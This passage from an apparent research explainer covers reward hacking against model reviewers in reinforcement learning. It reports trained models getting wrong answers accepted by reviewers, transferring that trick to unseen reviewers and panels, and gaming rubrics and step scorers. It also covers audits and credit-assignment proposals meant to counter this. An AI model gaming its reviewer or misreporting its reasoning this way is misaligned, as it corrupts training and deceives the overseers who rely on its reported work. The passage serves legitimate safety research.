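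A developer without a reference can reward agreement with a solution that the reviewer wrote without seeing the worker's. In three such training runs, Zhou's reviewer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. On programming problems, making the reviewer commit to its own solution first reduced the gap for a reviewer with 8 billion parameters but widened it for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The benefit was also smaller in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), where ten judges assessed answers to questions about images. Answering the questions themselves first raised the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 13%, about half as much as an instruction to decide conservatively did.

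### Changing the reviewer

A worker that has learned to satisfy one reviewer might not satisfy another. Zhou tested this by giving the Qwen model's wrong answers to reviewers that had played no part in its training:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

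Every new reviewer also accepted more of the wrong answers, although Llama's acceptance rose least. Using the three-model panel as the reward didn't solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and an outside reviewer also accepted more wrong answers. Switching reviewers between rounds would therefore not be a dependable fix, though a reviewer from another model family may slow the decline.

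Retraining a reviewer on the tricks that fooled it helps, but only against those tricks. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, retraining greatly reduced false acceptances during training, but a new search still found text that got wrong answers accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. A better reviewer can't enforce criteria it wasn't given. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that stronger reviewers reduced gaming, but models could still score higher on a checklist while their answers became less accurate and less relevant.

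### Human spot checks

A developer can't detect the errors a reviewer accepts from the reviewer's verdicts alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases with the same verdicts. In one case every accepted response is right, and in the other some are wrong. Training proceeds identically in both and leaves identical records, so no analysis of those records can tell the two cases apart. The developer needs outside information, such as a person's check of some of the accepted responses.

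Moya and colleagues tested such audits on a toy task in which a small Qwen model replaces a string of digits according to rules. The checker looks only at the last two digits, and each prompt includes a hint in which only those two are correct. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When a random quarter of the accepted responses were audited and the training was adjusted to make the exposed errors less likely, 95.2% were correct. Auditing all of them raised this to 97.2%. The audits in this task were always right, but human checks of long proofs will sometimes be wrong.

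If 8.7% of passed traces are flawed, as in the worked example, a random sample of 50 has only about a 1% chance of containing no flawed trace. If 1% are flawed, the chance is about 60%, so finding no flaws in a sample of that size is weak evidence against an error rate that low. Checking 50 traces could take 125 hours at the pace of the mathematicians who labelled Hard2Verify, who spent about two and a half hours on each solution.

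Sampling only the traces a reviewer passed would miss its false alarms. Yue and Vance recommend counting, before training starts, how often the reviewer rejects probably correct answers to each kind of question. This would have exposed the problem with questions about former states. Checking for false steps also leaves other risks. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

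### Rewarding steps for their contribution

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal without experiments so far, would use a check of the outcome, rather than a reviewer's judgment, to decide whether an attempt earns a reward. One or more reviewers would then read the trace and identify the steps that contributed to the solution, and only the tokens in those steps would receive the reward. Alternatively, the reviewers would remove the useless steps and the model would train on the edited trace.

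According to the proposal, a worker that games the reviewer can only shift reward from one part of its own trace to another, not turn a failed attempt into a successful one. The proposal also predicts that traces will become more honest, because a model should learn faster when the right steps are credited, and reviewers can credit them only if the trace shows the reasoning the model really used.

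This would block the failure in Zhou's experiment, where wrong answers earned rewards, but it leaves several problems. The simplest version rewards every token in a useful step, so longer steps would earn more reward unless the developer divides a fixed amount among each step's tokens. A step can also contribute to an answer without being true. All three cases in the course problem contributed to the total of 9, so a reviewer could credit the double count. And the reward still depends on what the trace contains, so a model could learn to write steps that look useful.

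The proposal acknowledges that misplaced credit could make a model worse. It recommends training only when several reviewers agree, but this doesn't protect against errors they share. The closest experimental support comes from a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey. When the researchers used a step scorer's verdict as the reward, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. They kept the model from gaming the scorer by using it only on problems where every attempt had failed. On all other problems, the answer check determined the reward.
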